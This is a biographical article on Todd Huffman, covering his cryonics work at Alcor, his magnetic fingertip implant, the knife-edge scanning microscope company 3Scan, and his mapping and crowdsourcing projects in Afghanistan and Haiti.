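# Todd Huffman, founder of 3Scan: a professional biography

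## Education, cryonics work and the magnetic implant

Todd Huffman (born 1980) is an American technology entrepreneur who started out in cryonics and the transhumanist movement and later built machines for imaging brains and other tissue. He co-founded 3Scan, a tissue-imaging company in San Francisco, and then E11 Bio, a brain-mapping organisation.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to extend human lifespan, senses and abilities. Many transhumanists support cryonics, the practice of preserving a person at very low temperature after legal death in the hope of reviving them later. *Cryonics* (2005), the magazine of the Alcor Life Extension Foundation in Scottsdale, Arizona, describes the goal as carrying patients forward to a time when medicine can repair cells and tissue far better than it can now.

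Whole brain emulation is the hypothetical copying of a brain's structure and function into software that behaves as the brain did. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) start from the hypothesis that a brain could be copied without understanding how it thinks, using a full record of its parts and connections and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. The map of connections between neurons, called the connectome, also matters to cryonicists, because if memory lies in those connections, preserving it depends on preserving them. In *Cryonics* (2012), the Alcor foundation said it had evidence that its methods preserve the connections under good conditions, and that it wanted more evidence.

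### Training

Nearly everything known about Huffman's early years comes from Huffman or Alcor, and the accounts do not always agree. In high school he qualified as a nurse's assistant and took a course for emergency medical technicians. He later cared for dementia patients, worked in emergency medicine and worked on the neurology ward of St. Louis University Hospital. He told BME, an online magazine about body modification, that his time on the ward left him interested in neuroscience and averse to medicine, but in his interview for Alcor's *Cryonics* (2003) he still planned to enter medical school within a couple of years, to work on ageing or neurology.

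Huffman began college at Southern Illinois University at Edwardsville, studying biology. He changed direction after attending Extro 4, a conference of the Extropy Institute, an early transhumanist organisation. There he talked with Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the emulation report, and came away wanting to study neuroscience. He transferred to California State University, Long Beach, where he designed his own neuroscience major, combining biochemistry, molecular biology, biopsychology and philosophy of mind. He graduated in 2003.

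He also researched cochlear implants for a time, which bypass damaged parts of the inner ear and stimulate the auditory nerve directly. He mostly analyzed data from recordings of patients' brainstem responses, but he also met some of the patients. He told BME he was fascinated that technology could give people a sense they naturally lacked.

Huffman has given slightly different accounts of how he found the Extropians. In the 2003 interview he said that a 1995 *Skeptic* magazine article led him to the institute's website. Alcor (2003), in its July news bulletin, quoted him as saying he was thirteen when he read the article, which would have been in 1993 or 1994, since he was born in 1980. He gave BME the same age, and named the philosophers Max More and Nick Bostrom among the writers who made him a transhumanist. In Alcor's 2012 profile of him, Chana de Wolf wrote that he learned of cryonics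 only at college, through the institute's email list, and met Alcor members at Extropian conferences. These accounts are broadly consistent if he read about the subject as a teenager and became seriously involved later. He said roughly this in 2003, explaining that his interest lasted for years and became active after a long conversation with Regina Pancake, an Alcor volunteer he knew from a futurist reading group in Los Angeles.

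### Work at Alcor and Suspended Animation

Pancake's introduction led Huffman to Charles Platt, who at the time ran Alcor's response to members' deaths. One night in November 2002, Platt called as Huffman was leaving a final exam and asked him to help with an unexpected case, and Huffman went. Starting that month, Alcor handled five cases in California in quick succession, and Huffman took part in this series. He also became joint coordinator of the southern California volunteers, a role that included looking after equipment.

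Field teams try to limit the damage that begins when blood stops flowing. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* explains that members wear a medical bracelet with instructions for whoever finds them to cool the body, inject a blood thinner, keep up chest compressions and call Alcor. The work goes much faster when a team is already at the bedside, as it was when Alcor's co-founder Fred Chamberlain died in March 2012. Huffman had no part in that case. According to Alcor's report, one minute after a nurse pronounced death, the team was giving Chamberlain an anaesthetic and anti-clotting drugs through a line into the shinbone. At six minutes he was in an ice bath with a machine compressing his chest, and at 65 minutes he reached Alcor's operating room. The staff removed his head, since he had chosen to have only that preserved, and pumped in a solution that lets tissue harden like glass instead of forming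 ice crystals. Deep cooling began a little over seven hours after death.

Alcor (2003) admitted in its May bulletin that someone had left a clamp open during a recent operation, which wasted protective solution, and that confusion over a death certificate had delayed another case overnight. In the same bulletin, Alcor announced that Huffman would join the staff once he had his degree. He started as a research assistant on 5 June 2003, and one of his stated aims was to eliminate "one-point failures", where a single mistake can ruin a case. He began documenting the procedure and building an inventory system so that the team could restock faster between cases.

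His research duties included intermediate temperature storage. Tissue that has absorbed enough protective solution turns glassy at about −125 °C, but Alcor kept its patients in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. During those last 70 degrees of cooling, some parts of the brain cool faster than others, and the strain can crack it. Brian Wowk, a biophysicist at the company 21st Century Medicine, had just shown Alcor a prototype that used foam insulation and two small heaters to keep a container inside the nitrogen at a steady, warmer temperature. Huffman was to study the method.

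He also wanted to find out whether memory survives the procedure. Alcor's 2004 budget included "Todd Huffman's insect memory project" (Alcor, 2004), presumably an attempt to answer the same question in a simpler animal.

It is uncertain how long he stayed full-time. He told BME that he would work at Alcor for two years before graduate school, but de Wolf writes that he worked there for about a year. The shorter figure looks right. It would mean he left in mid-2004, soon after the budget with the insect project, with enough time to complete the master's degree in bioinformatics, the computational study of biological data, that he received from Arizona State University in 2006. The date he became an Alcor member is also uncertain. De Wolf gives 2002, but according to Alcor's July 2003 bulletin he joined "this year". The bulletin is probably more reliable because it was written at the time,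 though he may have applied in one year and completed the arrangements in the next.

After starting graduate school, Huffman continued to consult for Alcor and for Suspended Animation, Inc., mostly doing fieldwork and training other responders. Cryonics Archive's *About Suspended Animation, Inc* reproduces the firm's description of itself as a for-profit company, set up in South Florida in 2002, that sends teams to dying clients and handles the first cooling and the transport but leaves long-term storage to others. Huffman and Jones's *Cryopreservation Case Report* describes a man who first approached Alcor when his stomach cancer was already inoperable. Drake's *Alcor Case Report for Patient A-2061* (2009) lists Huffman as a contractor on a case that June, six years after Alcor hired him.

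In 2003 Huffman described himself as a life extensionist first, with cryonics as "a backup strategy" in case treatments for ageing came too late. Alcor's *Cryonics* published his article on the members' bracelet in 2004, and by 2012 he had the bracelet's instructions tattooed on his torso.

### The fingertip magnet

While working at Alcor, Huffman had a small magnet implanted in the tip of his left ring finger. He worked with Steve Haworth, a body-modification artist known for his implants, and Jesse Jarrell, a designer and machinist who made them. *Magnetic Implant* (Jarrell, 2006) traces the idea to a friend of Jarrell's who worked in a stereo shop and got an iron filing stuck in his finger. The friend found that he could tell magnetised speaker magnets from demagnetised ones by the way the filing moved. Jarrell reasoned that a strong magnet would produce much more sensation than the filing.

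Huffman did the medical reading. He worried that the magnet would attract iron from broken-down red blood cells and irritate the tissue around it. He told BME that there was plenty of research and that it reassured him. Jarrell remembered the research as less reassuring, with nothing significant either way, one study that attributed tissue damage to strong magnetism, and several that pointed to the contrary. Jarrell recalled that they decided together that the risk was reasonable. They chose the left ring finger because they thought a person would miss that fingertip least.

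The implant was a stack of five gold-plated discs of neodymium alloy, which is used to make the strongest common permanent magnets. Each disc was about 1.6 millimetres across and 0.8 millimetres thick. Jarrell dip-coated the stack with layers of silicone rubber to seal it from the body, and Haworth inserted it. Huffman said that feeling returned by the next morning and full sensitivity within a week.

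The magnet has no wiring and relies on the fingertip's many touch receptors, nerve endings that respond when the skin around them moves. An outside magnetic field pulls and twists the implant, which presses on the tissue and makes the receptors fire as they would for any touch. A steady field produces steady pressure, but the field around a motor or transformer reverses many times a second, so the magnet vibrates and the wearer feels a buzz. The range is short because the field of a small source weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance reduces its strength to about an eighth.

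Huffman compared sensing a bar magnet to brushing a finger across a large invisible marshmallow, and said he could tell its polarity from several inches away. He said alternating fields were easier to notice. He reported sensing the motor inside an electric can opener at about six inches and the security gate of a video store at two and a half to three feet, his record at the time. Jarrell said that a few weeks after the operation Huffman was locating transformers inside closed electronic casings.

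All of this is self-report, backed up only by the friend who had built the device. Huffman told BME that he could distinguish different frequencies, but said in the same answer that he had not yet run experiments to measure his sensitivity. A proper test could simply have hidden a coil, switched it on and off at random, and counted how often he was right. The press did not check his claims, and Engadget's *Magnetic implant gives body modder a sixth sense* only repeated what he said about the library scanner and the can opener. The basic effect is hardly in doubt, since the physics is ordinary, but the distances at which he could sense fields and how finely he could distinguish them are less certain.

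Huffman described the implant as "more effective as a conceptual tool" than as something for real-world use, and doubted that this kind of implant would ever prove useful. He valued how it changed his attention. He had walked through library security gates hundreds of times, knowing how they worked, but had never thought about the field passing through him until he felt it. He wanted to develop one part of the idea, feedback from computers through touch.

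The journalist Quinn Norton went to Arizona for the same procedure. In a radio interview transcribed as WLRN's *Wave of the Future* (2006), she said the people doing it were not medical practitioners and had no access to anaesthetics. They numbed her finger in ice, cut a pocket beside the nerves, slid in a silicone-coated magnet and stitched it up, all in under ten minutes. She too felt live cables and parts of her laptop, and telephone lines on the outside of houses startled her. Her account is useful because she had no part in making the implant, and her claims are more modest than Huffman's. With a lamp cord, she said, she more or less had to touch it. She told the interviewer that the operation wasn't safe and that she wouldn't recommend it to friends or family. According to Mind Hacks' *Implanting magnets for a sixth sense*, she suffered an infection and her magnet broke up.

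The implant's weak point was its silicone coating. Liquid silicone draws away from sharp edges as it sets, so a dipped magnet has its thinnest coating at the corners, and a fingertip is squeezed whenever its owner types or grips something. Jarrell designed a mould to give an even coat but got only a handful of good pieces from it, and others went back to dipping. Shannon Larratt, the founder of the magazine BME, had magnets in both hands. In BME's *Another two months of magnetic implants*, he reported that a significant share of the small ones were already breaking down and called them in effect a defective product. Huffman's was still in place in March 2006, but Jarrell wrote that by then it had been bothering Huffman, who was thinking of having it removed.

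### Oxford, BIL and Humanity+

After his master's degree, Huffman enrolled in a doctoral programme at Arizona State's Biodesign Institute. He left without finishing, de Wolf wrote, to work on science and technology in unstable and conflict-ridden places.

In these years Huffman also mixed with people who wanted to copy brains into software. On 26 and 27 May 2007 the Future of Humanity Institute held a workshop in Oxford, where invited specialists in neuroscience, scanning, computing and nanotechnology discussed what whole brain emulation would require. Sandberg and Bostrom's report, which grew out of the workshop, thanks thirteen participants, including Huffman. The list is evidence that he took part, but it doesn't record what he contributed. It also includes Bruce McCormick, the pioneer of the knife-edge scanning microscope. Huffman had encountered the microscope as a student and would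 later try to turn it into a business.

The BIL conference grew out of a trip that Bill Erickson and a friend were planning to Monterey, California, during TED, the conference of short talks, in the hope of meeting some of its attendees afterwards. Erickson recalled in *Announcing BIL* that he invited others along, and Huffman suggested that they hold their own conference so that they would have "something to do". The name pairs with TED, after the film *Bill & Ted's Excellent Adventure*. Laughing Squid's *BIL, An Open, Self-Organizing Alternative to TED* gives the dates as 1 and 2 March 2008 and the venue as a park complex in the town. TED was by invitation and cost $6,000, while BIL was an open "unconference", where attendees make the programme. Kevin Kelly, a TED regular, wrote on his blog The Technium that a shadow conference had emerged in response to TED's price and tight scripting.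 Alcor's 2012 profile described BIL as still running, free to attend and held down the street from TED.

Huffman gained a formal post in the transhumanist movement the next year, when members of Humanity+ elected him to one of five board seats for 2009 and 2010. Humanity+, which had recently changed its name from the World Transhumanist Association, was the movement's main membership body. The other four seats went to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the writers Sonia Arrison and George Dvorsky, and Mike LaTorra (Mormon Transhumanist Association, *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board*, 2009). The board set policy goals and oversaw the organization's work. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *January 2009 Humanity+ (WTA) Board Elections* (2008) states that the new directors would have to revise the Transhumanist Declaration, raise money, build up local chapters and publish a new magazine,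 *H+*. It is unclear how much of this work Huffman was responsible for.

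## The knife-edge microscope and the rise and end of 3Scan

Bruce McCormick, who attended the same Oxford workshop as Huffman, trained as a physicist and moved into computing. He came to Texas A&M University in 1983 as the first head of its computer science department and later founded its Brain Networks Laboratory. He wanted to reconstruct the architecture of a whole mammalian brain, cell by cell, and no existing tool could do that. MRI covers a whole brain but can't show individual cells. Electron microscopes could show synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, but then only in tiny pieces of tissue.

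McCormick's solution was the knife-edge scanning microscope (KESM), which slices tissue with a diamond knife and photographs each slice as it comes off. McCormick (2002), in *Development of the Brain Tissue Scanner*, described the design while his laboratory was still installing the parts. By 2004 a prototype was producing pictures of stained mouse brain, as McCormick and Mayerich reported in *Three-Dimensional Imaging Using Knife-Edge Scanning Microscopy*. The National Science Foundation and a Texas state board funded the work. But McCormick (2006), in *KESM 1.5 Optics and Cameras*, wrote that nobody had yet scanned and reconstructed a whole organ, even from a small animal, at a resolution finer than a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre). He died in December 2007, seven months before his laboratory began scanning its first whole mouse brain.

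Huffman was already thinking about how to automate microscopy when he met McCormick during his master's degree in bioinformatics, according to Xconomy's *With a Knife as a Microscope, 3Scan Maps in 3D*. His biography at the Brain Preservation Foundation says he started a company because he feared that the technology would languish after McCormick's death. The university still held the patent, so Huffman went back and licensed it. "It's something we need to do to move biology forward," he told Xconomy.

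According to the foundation's biography, he had worked with the technology since 2005. The biography in Worth gives the same date in nearly identical wording, so the two probably count as one source. According to another account, he was a researcher at Texas A&M in 2003. That is hard to reconcile with his finishing his degree in California that year and joining Alcor's staff in Arizona in June. He may have heard of the microscope by then, but 2005 is the better date for when he began working with it.

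### How the machine works

In ordinary histology, a technician sets tissue in wax, cuts a few thin slices by hand, lays them on glass and stains them for a pathologist to examine. Slices fold and stretch as they are moved to the glass, so making a three-dimensional picture requires working out how they fitted together. The KESM cuts and photographs a whole block of already stained tissue in one operation.

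The fullest description is in *Multiscale exploration of mouse brain microstructures using the knife-edge scanning microscope* (2011), a paper Huffman co-wrote about two whole mouse brains. The team soaked each brain for 10 to 16 weeks in a Golgi stain, a solution of chromium and mercury salts. The stain blackens only a small fraction of neurons but fills those almost completely, so their branches stand out against a clear background. Each brain then spent a week in ammonium hydroxide and six weeks in increasingly strong alcohol to remove the water, before the team infiltrated it with a hard plastic resin. Preparation took four to five months. In other work, the laboratory used India ink to show blood vessels or Nissl stains to show cell bodies.

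A motorised stage then carries the block under water against a diamond knife fixed to a granite bridge. Each pass shaves off a strip one micrometre thick. The knife is narrower than a mouse brain, so the machine cuts each layer in eight to ten parallel strips, which McCormick compared to ploughing a field.

The diamond knife also lights the tissue. Light enters through the back of the transparent knife, comes out along the cutting edge, and shines through the strip of tissue sliding over it. A microscope lens points at that edge, and behind the lens a line-scan camera records one row of pixels at a time as the tissue moves past, much as a flatbed scanner does. The camera captures the tissue before it can crumple. Because the knife separates the strip from the block, light scattered from deeper tissue doesn't blur the image. A pump then washes the strip away.

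The stage tracks its position to within about 25 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), so the images are nearly aligned from the start. Software evens out the lighting, removes marks left by nicks and vibration in the blade, and stacks the images into a volume.

This speed and alignment come with drawbacks. The stain has to soak through an entire organ, which rules out many of the stains pathologists use on thin slices, and the cutting destroys the sample, so nobody can restain a suspicious slice a second way. During the first Golgi scan, between 7 July and 8 August 2008, a wrongly configured image buffer left the left frontal lobe and parts of the right frontal and left temporal lobes out of the images. The knife had sliced the whole brain, so the team could not rescan the missing tissue. They scanned a second brain between 8 June and 4 August 2010 and captured all of it, though with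 more noise in the images.

In 2002, McCormick planned to cut a mouse brain into 12,000 layers, each half a micrometre thick, producing a ribbon of tissue 2.5 kilometres long. Cutting it at 11 millimetres a second would take 63 hours, or about 100 with overheads. But the brains of 2008 and 2010 took one and two months of elapsed time respectively, even with layers twice as thick. *Visible rodent brain-wide networks at single-neuron resolution*, a review of whole-brain imaging, lists the obstacles that remained: fine structures deformed unevenly, the knife chattered unpredictably, and the sample preparation had to match the cutting. A rival group reduced the chatter by separating the lighting from the knife.

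### What a terabyte of brain contains

In his 2012 interview for Alcor's magazine, Huffman said that the first machine could take a cubic centimetre of tissue, "the size of a mouse brain", and that this produced about a terabyte of data. A cubic centimetre contains 10¹² cubic micrometres and a terabyte is 10¹² bytes, so this is about one byte per cubic micrometre, enough to record a single shade of grey.

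The published images are somewhat finer than this. Each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, measures 0.6 × 0.7 × 1.0 micrometres, or 0.42 cubic micrometres. At one byte per voxel, a full cubic centimetre would need about 2.4 terabytes. *Synchrotron radiation-based tomography of an entire mouse brain with sub-micron voxels* (2024) puts a mouse brain at about half a cubic centimetre, which would need 1.2 terabytes. SciCrunch's *KESM brain atlas* entry lists about 1.5 terabytes per brain. Huffman also said that 3Scan's new machine would hold 125 cubic centimetres and produce several hundred terabytes, which matches the 300 terabytes that volume would need at the same resolution. His figures are therefore sound if the terabyte refers to a mouse brain rather than a full cubic centimetre.

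The lens limits the detail further. McCormick's report estimates the smallest distance at which a lens can separate two points as

d = 0.77 × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. He planned to use green light of 532 nanometres and a lens with an aperture of 0.8, which gives 512 nanometres. The two Golgi brains were scanned through a weaker lens, with an aperture of 0.3. For the same green light the formula then gives about 1,370 nanometres, or 1.4 micrometres. Voxels of 0.6 or 0.7 micrometres suit that lens well, since sampling theory calls for about two samples per resolvable distance, but smaller voxels would have added data without adding detail.

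Capillaries are several micrometres wide and the cell bodies of neurons are often 10 or more, so the machine could map both. It could also follow a neuron's thicker branches, and some thin ones if they were dark and isolated. But many axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are well under a micrometre across, and the gap at a synapse is only about 20 nanometres. So two axons running side by side would merge into one line, and a branch touching another cell would look the same as one passing close by. The Golgi stain also leaves most of the neurons at the other end of those connections invisible, and staining all of them would turn the picture into a solid mass at this resolution.

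Tracing every synapse takes voxels of roughly 10 nanometres. A million of those fit in a cubic micrometre, so a mouse brain would need about 500,000 terabytes of storage. The US government's MICrONS programme, which set out to map the connections in just one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, needed petabytes (thousands of terabytes).

Blood vessels suited the KESM much better. According to the Optical Society's 2011 announcement *Fast new method for mapping blood vessels may aid cancer research*, the Texas machine could image a mouse brain's vessels, from arteries to the smallest capillaries, in less than two days at full production speed. The laboratory also scanned octopus brains and a mouse lung, according to the NSF's summary of a grant for turning the one-off prototype into an instrument others could copy. Researchers have continued to use KESM data since 3Scan ended. *DVNet* (2020) used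 KESM images of mouse cortex that show cell nuclei and vessels, and *GPU-Accelerated RSF Level Set Evolution for Large-Scale Microvascular Segmentation* (2024) tested a method for tracing vessels on an ink-filled KESM brain.

### From brain maps to tumours

Huffman started 3Scan with three others. According to FinSMEs, a business news site, Huffman was chief executive, Megan Klimen chief operating officer, Matthew Goodman chief technology officer and Cody Daniel chief engineer. Daniel recalled in MIT Technology Review's *A robotic microscope brings pathology up to speed* (2019) that he had met Huffman at a party at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where they talked about neuroscience and brain uploading.

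Sources disagree about whether the company began in 2010 or 2011. Holley gave 2011 in Xconomy's 2015 article and 2010 a year later in *Tissue Analyzer 3Scan Builds Out Machine Learning With $14M Series B*. The company's announcement of its 2015 funding (3Scan, 2015) says 2011. According to Alcor's profile, the earliest account, Huffman founded 3Scan in 2010 as a spin-out working with Texas A&M and began bringing in engineers in 2011, which could explain both dates. Goodman, writing as meawoppl in *3Scan* (2019), said in May 2019 that he had spent a bit more than eight years on it, which puts his own start in early 2011 or shortly before.

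The founders' first job was to turn the laboratory's experimental device into a product. Goodman recalled that after a few years they had three new-generation machines running, all much smaller, faster and more reliable than the prototype. The first customer was DARPA, the US military's research agency, with a $30,000 project. In the summer of 2014 the company sold its first machine, to Kettering University in Michigan, where it already had a connection. Jaerock Kwon, who had worked on the prototype's control software, was at Kettering by then, and he and Huffman were co-authors on Choe, Mayerich and colleagues' *Specimen Preparation, Imaging, and Analysis Protocols for Knife-edge Scanning Microscopy*. The Brain Networks Laboratory was another early client.

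In 2012 Huffman described the work as a step towards reverse engineering the brain's circuits. By January 2015 the company was presenting itself as a way to modernise pathology, with neuroscience as one application among several. To explain the commercial case, he gave Xconomy the example of a drug that may change how a tumour's blood vessels grow and branch. A company testing the drug would want to measure that change across the whole tumour. The machine also imaged vessels better than anything else. Its optics could not supply the detail needed for brain mapping, but drug developers could use the detail it already captured.

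3Scan also moved towards selling a service instead of machines, because few laboratories could handle terabytes of images a day. Customers sent in tissue, and 3Scan stained, embedded and scanned it and analysed the results. By July 2016 it had contracts with several large drug companies to image tumours in mice, according to a company release published in Drug Discovery and Development as *3Scan Raises $14M To Usher In New Era Of Computational Pathology* (2016). MedCity News described the work more modestly that month, as pilot projects with a small group of drug companies, which 3Scan did not name. The company never moved into clinical diagnosis, which would have needed regulatory approval.

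The company had 11 employees in early 2015 and about 35 by 2017. Huffman told MedCity News in 2015 that its early money included about $350,000 from Breakout Labs, a programme for young science companies run by the investor Peter Thiel's foundation, and then $1.5 million in seed funding. The venture firm Lux Capital led a $6.7 million round in January 2015, and Lux and Data Collective led a $14 million round in July 2016. These two rounds total $20.7 million, or $22.2 million with the seed money, which explains why some accounts give $21 million and others $22 million. Accounts that credit $22 million to two rounds leave the seed round out of their count.

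Josh Wolfe, who interviewed Huffman for Forbes in January 2015, had a financial interest in making 3Scan look good. He was a co-founder and managing partner of Lux Capital, and the interview appeared the day after 3Scan announced Lux's investment and Wolfe's seat on its board. The interview is still useful for what Huffman said.

### A year's work in a day

Klimen told MedCity News in 2016 that one machine could cut as many samples in a day as a human pathologist could in a year. MIT Technology Review's profile of Daniel gives rates of about 12 slices an hour by hand and 1,000 by machine. At those rates, a person working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would cut 24,000 slices in a year, and a machine running nonstop would cut the same number in a day, so the claim holds on the company's own numbers. The company also gave a top speed of 3,600 slices an hour, according to Fierce Biotech's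 *3Scan raises $14M Series B to build out digital pathology tech*. At that speed, a day's output would equal more than three years of manual work. Matthew Ocko of Data Collective credited the platform with the output of "thousands of human histologists", but one machine would match about 250 of them at 1,000 slices an hour and about 900 at top speed.

The Texas prototype was far slower. It cut one of its two Golgi brains into 5,572 layers, averaging between about 100 and 170 layers a day, depending on which brain that was. Each layer took at least eight passes of the knife, so the count also depends on whether a slice means a pass or a full layer. The comparison leaves out preparation, which took months for a Golgi brain. Other stains can be quicker, but faster cutting does not shorten preparation.

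It is harder to say whether the extra sections are worth having. Klimen said that 3Scan took 10,000 sections where others took five or 20, and that it could compare 200 tumours before and after treatment. That would be two million sections, or 83 days of nonstop cutting on one machine at 1,000 an hour. A histologist taking 20 sections from each tumour would need only 4,000, which would take about 42 working days. The machine is therefore much faster if a study needs the whole tumour, but slower if 20 sections would give the same answer. Klimen argued that they often would not, because a small sample can miss a change in how the vessels branch. That is plausible, since vessels are hard to follow through a few sections, but a drug company would want evidence from its own tumours before paying for 10,000.

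### Strateos

In June 2019, 3Scan joined with Transcriptic, a company that ran robotic laboratories researchers could use over the internet, under the new name Strateos. The announcement described Strateos as a technology partner for drug companies that "combines" the two businesses. Goodman called the deal a merger, while later summaries describe it as an acquisition. Deciding which it was would require knowing the terms, especially what 3Scan's shareholders received, but either way 3Scan stopped operating as an independent company. Klimen later became founding director of the Filecoin Foundation, which supports decentralised data storage. It is unclear how long Strateos kept the microscopes running or what eventually became of the combined business.

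## Work in Afghanistan and Haiti, defence contracting and MobileCoin

In 2007 Huffman began a second line of work, in technology for war zones and disasters, which later overlapped with his years at 3Scan. It started with the Synergy Strike Force, a loose group of volunteers and contractors around Dave Warner, a doctor and neuroscientist who had once been an army drill instructor. Huffman first volunteered with the group from the United States, according to *Mai Tais, More Eyes, and Mercenaries* (2023) by Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who investigates military contractors. Warner knew Huffman's associates from Burning Man, the annual festival in the Nevada desert, which Warner considered a good place to test people and equipment before sending them to a disaster.

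The group's base was the Taj, a guest house in Jalalabad in eastern Afghanistan. Warner first went there in 2006, when the United Nations ran it, and learned more in one evening at its bar than in a week of official meetings. He later took over the lease and gave free beer to foreigners who brought him data. Pacific Standard's *The Merry Pranksters Who Hacked the Afghan War* lists construction plans, water surveys, clinic locations and polling sites among the things he collected. He passed them on to the UN, the Pentagon and anyone else who asked. Most members were volunteers sponsored by Warner's company, MindTel, which got its money from the Pentagon's intelligence office and the military research agency DARPA.

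### The FabFi network

In May 2008 the Taj acquired a Fab Lab, a workshop with computer-controlled tools. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) oversaw the lab, the National Science Foundation paid for it, and Huffman helped install it remotely. The people there built FabFi, a wireless network that carried the guest house's internet connection across the city. Huffman told Wired in May 2012 that some of the lab's Afghan students had thought of combining ordinary routers with directional antennas.

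A Wi-Fi router normally sends its signal in all directions, so it soon becomes too weak to use. A metal reflector behind the antenna focuses the signal into a beam and gathers incoming signals, so two routers with reflectors facing each other can communicate over much longer distances if nothing blocks the path. Benton Institute's *Afghanistan's Amazing DIY Internet* puts the cost of a node at about $60, using boards, wires, plastic tubs and cans. In a mesh network, nodes also relay traffic for one another, so a building out of sight of the Taj could connect through one that was in sight. The public hospital, at the end of the longest link, passed the connection on to a growing number of places in the city centre, according to Shareable. After a local school received laptops, families nearby used the internet and Wikipedia for the first time, as *introducing afghans to wikipedia* (2011) describes.

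The mesh could share only the bandwidth of the satellite dish on the Taj's roof. CNI Technical Services' *Research and Analysis Project for UNCLASSIFIED Information Sharing in Afghanistan* (2011), a contractor's report for the US National Defense University, gives the starting speed as one megabit per second. Twenty people using it at once would have had 50 kilobits per second each, about the speed of a dial-up modem. The speed varied later, but Benton's phrase "high-speed Internet network" probably fits the links between buildings better than the satellite connection.

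An MIT team contrasted FabFi with a World Bank project to bring the internet to Afghanistan. Futurismic's *Lo-fi wi-fi network springing up from junk in Jalalabad* (2010) quotes the team as writing that the World Bank project should have taken 18 months but was still unfinished after seven years and hundreds of millions of dollars. The comparison is too favourable to FabFi, because the World Bank was trying to bring a connection into the country, while FabFi distributed one that the American government was already paying for.

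The government money appears to have come from a defence or intelligence agency, but accounts differ on which one. CNI Technical Services named the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Tim Lynch, a security contractor who once shared the lease with Warner, said it was DARPA. Warner told Poulson it was a different agency, mainly involved in lethal targeting, which he was not free to name.

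### Medical links and the end of the money

Huffman also freelanced for aid organisations, companies and the US Departments of State and Defense, usually in teams of three to six. In his 2012 interview with Alcor's magazine, Cryonics, he described setting up medical communications in rural Afghanistan, where a clinic might be able to take an X-ray but have no radiologist to read it. His team set up a connection so staff could send the image to a larger hospital and get an answer, and trained the doctors to use it. He said nothing of the kind had existed there before. He gave no figures for how many clinics took part or how long the links lasted.

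The hospital in Jalalabad used its connection to build a database of public health records, which it exchanged with a local aid organisation that tracked young people's health. This is one of the clearer benefits in CNI Technical Services' report, but the contractor was recommending the Taj as a model and so had reason to present it favourably.

The money began to run out at the end of 2011, when a DARPA contract expired. In February 2012, American soldiers burned copies of the Koran at Bagram Air Base, and the riots that followed drove out the three foreigners who lived at the Taj full-time. Wired reported in May that the city's network was running out of cash and time. On 11 August, gunmen on motorcycles killed Mehrab Saraj, the guest house's Afghan manager. Poulson blames the Taliban, but Pacific Standard reported that the team didn't know whether Saraj was killed for working with the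 foreigners or over a local grievance. Warner kept the Taj open on his savings until the end of the year, and the group dispersed.

### Maps for an election and an earthquake

Huffman's best-documented work in Afghanistan concerned the presidential election of August 2009. He and Warner found that international monitors were using Landsat satellite pictures, in which whole village compounds were a blur. Landsat's standard pixel is 30 metres across, too coarse to show the entrances to a polling station. According to CNI Technical Services, Huffman worked with the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to obtain pictures with a resolution finer than one metre. Google and several mapping groups helped to combine them with road data and with software for collecting reports by text message. A monitor could send "AA: 9", for example, to report nine votes for Abdullah Abdullah. Huffman carried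 the whole system to the Taj on a Mac Mini.

The team at the Taj then joined Alive in Afghanistan, a project that used the crisis-mapping software Ushahidi to collect reports of fraud and violence and publish them online. CNI Technical Services called the team the only monitors in eastern Afghanistan publishing in real time. The organisers had planned to use the site again for a run-off, which the authorities cancelled in November. MediaShift (2010) reported that the site's Afghan partner, the Pajhwok news agency, kept it running for news of daily life.

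The road data came from OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world that volunteers edit. Before volunteers can trace an aerial photograph, technicians correct it for the camera's angle and the shape of the ground, then match it to known coordinates. The owner must also grant a suitable licence for volunteers to legally add what they trace. Volunteers then draw roads as chains of points, labelled by type, and buildings as closed outlines. A computer can search this data or use it to plan a route.

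People who are there have to supply details such as street names or whether a building is a clinic. The election team had a tool for this, Walking Papers, which printed the map so that someone could write on it and scan the notes back in.

Huffman used similar methods after the earthquake in Haiti in January 2010. According to accounts of his mapping in the two countries, he coordinated large imports of aerial imagery from the State Department and the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, updated the licences on existing road databases, and trained local people to edit the map. The training mattered because volunteers abroad could trace streets but seldom knew their names, and local editors were needed to keep the map current after the volunteers lost interest.

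### More Eyes

Huffman's work in Haiti led him to DARPA. Sharon Weinberger, a journalist who wrote the DARPA history *The Imagineers of War*, describes a chance meeting in Washington in 2010 at which he talked to agency officials about gathering information from crowds. The agency was developing a similar programme called More Eyes. Ryan Paterson, a former Marine and a senior official in DARPA's field unit, soon spent a month at the Taj, where he tended bar. In 2010 Huffman was also chief scientist of Sofcoast, a firm developing cheap helium balloons for surveillance.

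More Eyes aimed to collect what American intelligence officers called "white" information, about civilians and their surroundings, as opposed to "red" information about insurgents and "green" information about the Afghan government and its forces. Paterson, Huffman and two others described the results in a May 2011 paper, which Poulson later published. In their most successful trial, a Jalalabad radio station broadcast questions and listeners replied with more than 12,000 text messages. Other trials involved midwives and farming projects. Weinberger also describes contests in which teams of Afghans mapped streets and buildings with GPS phones, and the winning team kept its phones.

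The programme fell short of its aims. The team found that only 4 per cent of the population had the access and skills to use the internet, and an even smaller share in the countryside, which ruled out most methods that had worked elsewhere. The radio trial did better because it needed only a radio and a basic phone. By September 2011, three MindTel contractors were using the same method with an army brigade in a psychological operation near the Pakistani border. They broadcast questions such as what most threatened the listener's village. Poulson does not name Huffman as one of the three.

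### IST Research

When the DARPA work ended in late 2011, Paterson continued it through his company, IST Research, and Huffman became its chief crowdsourcing architect. A conference biography from Constellation Research calls Huffman a co-founder of IST. Poulson writes that Paterson founded the company on 19 March 2008, but in the same article calls Huffman Paterson's "fellow co-founder from The Taj". Both can be true if "co-founder" refers to the crowdsourcing business, which grew out of the two men's work in Jalalabad. By February 2015, Huffman was a vice-president of IST while also running 3Scan.

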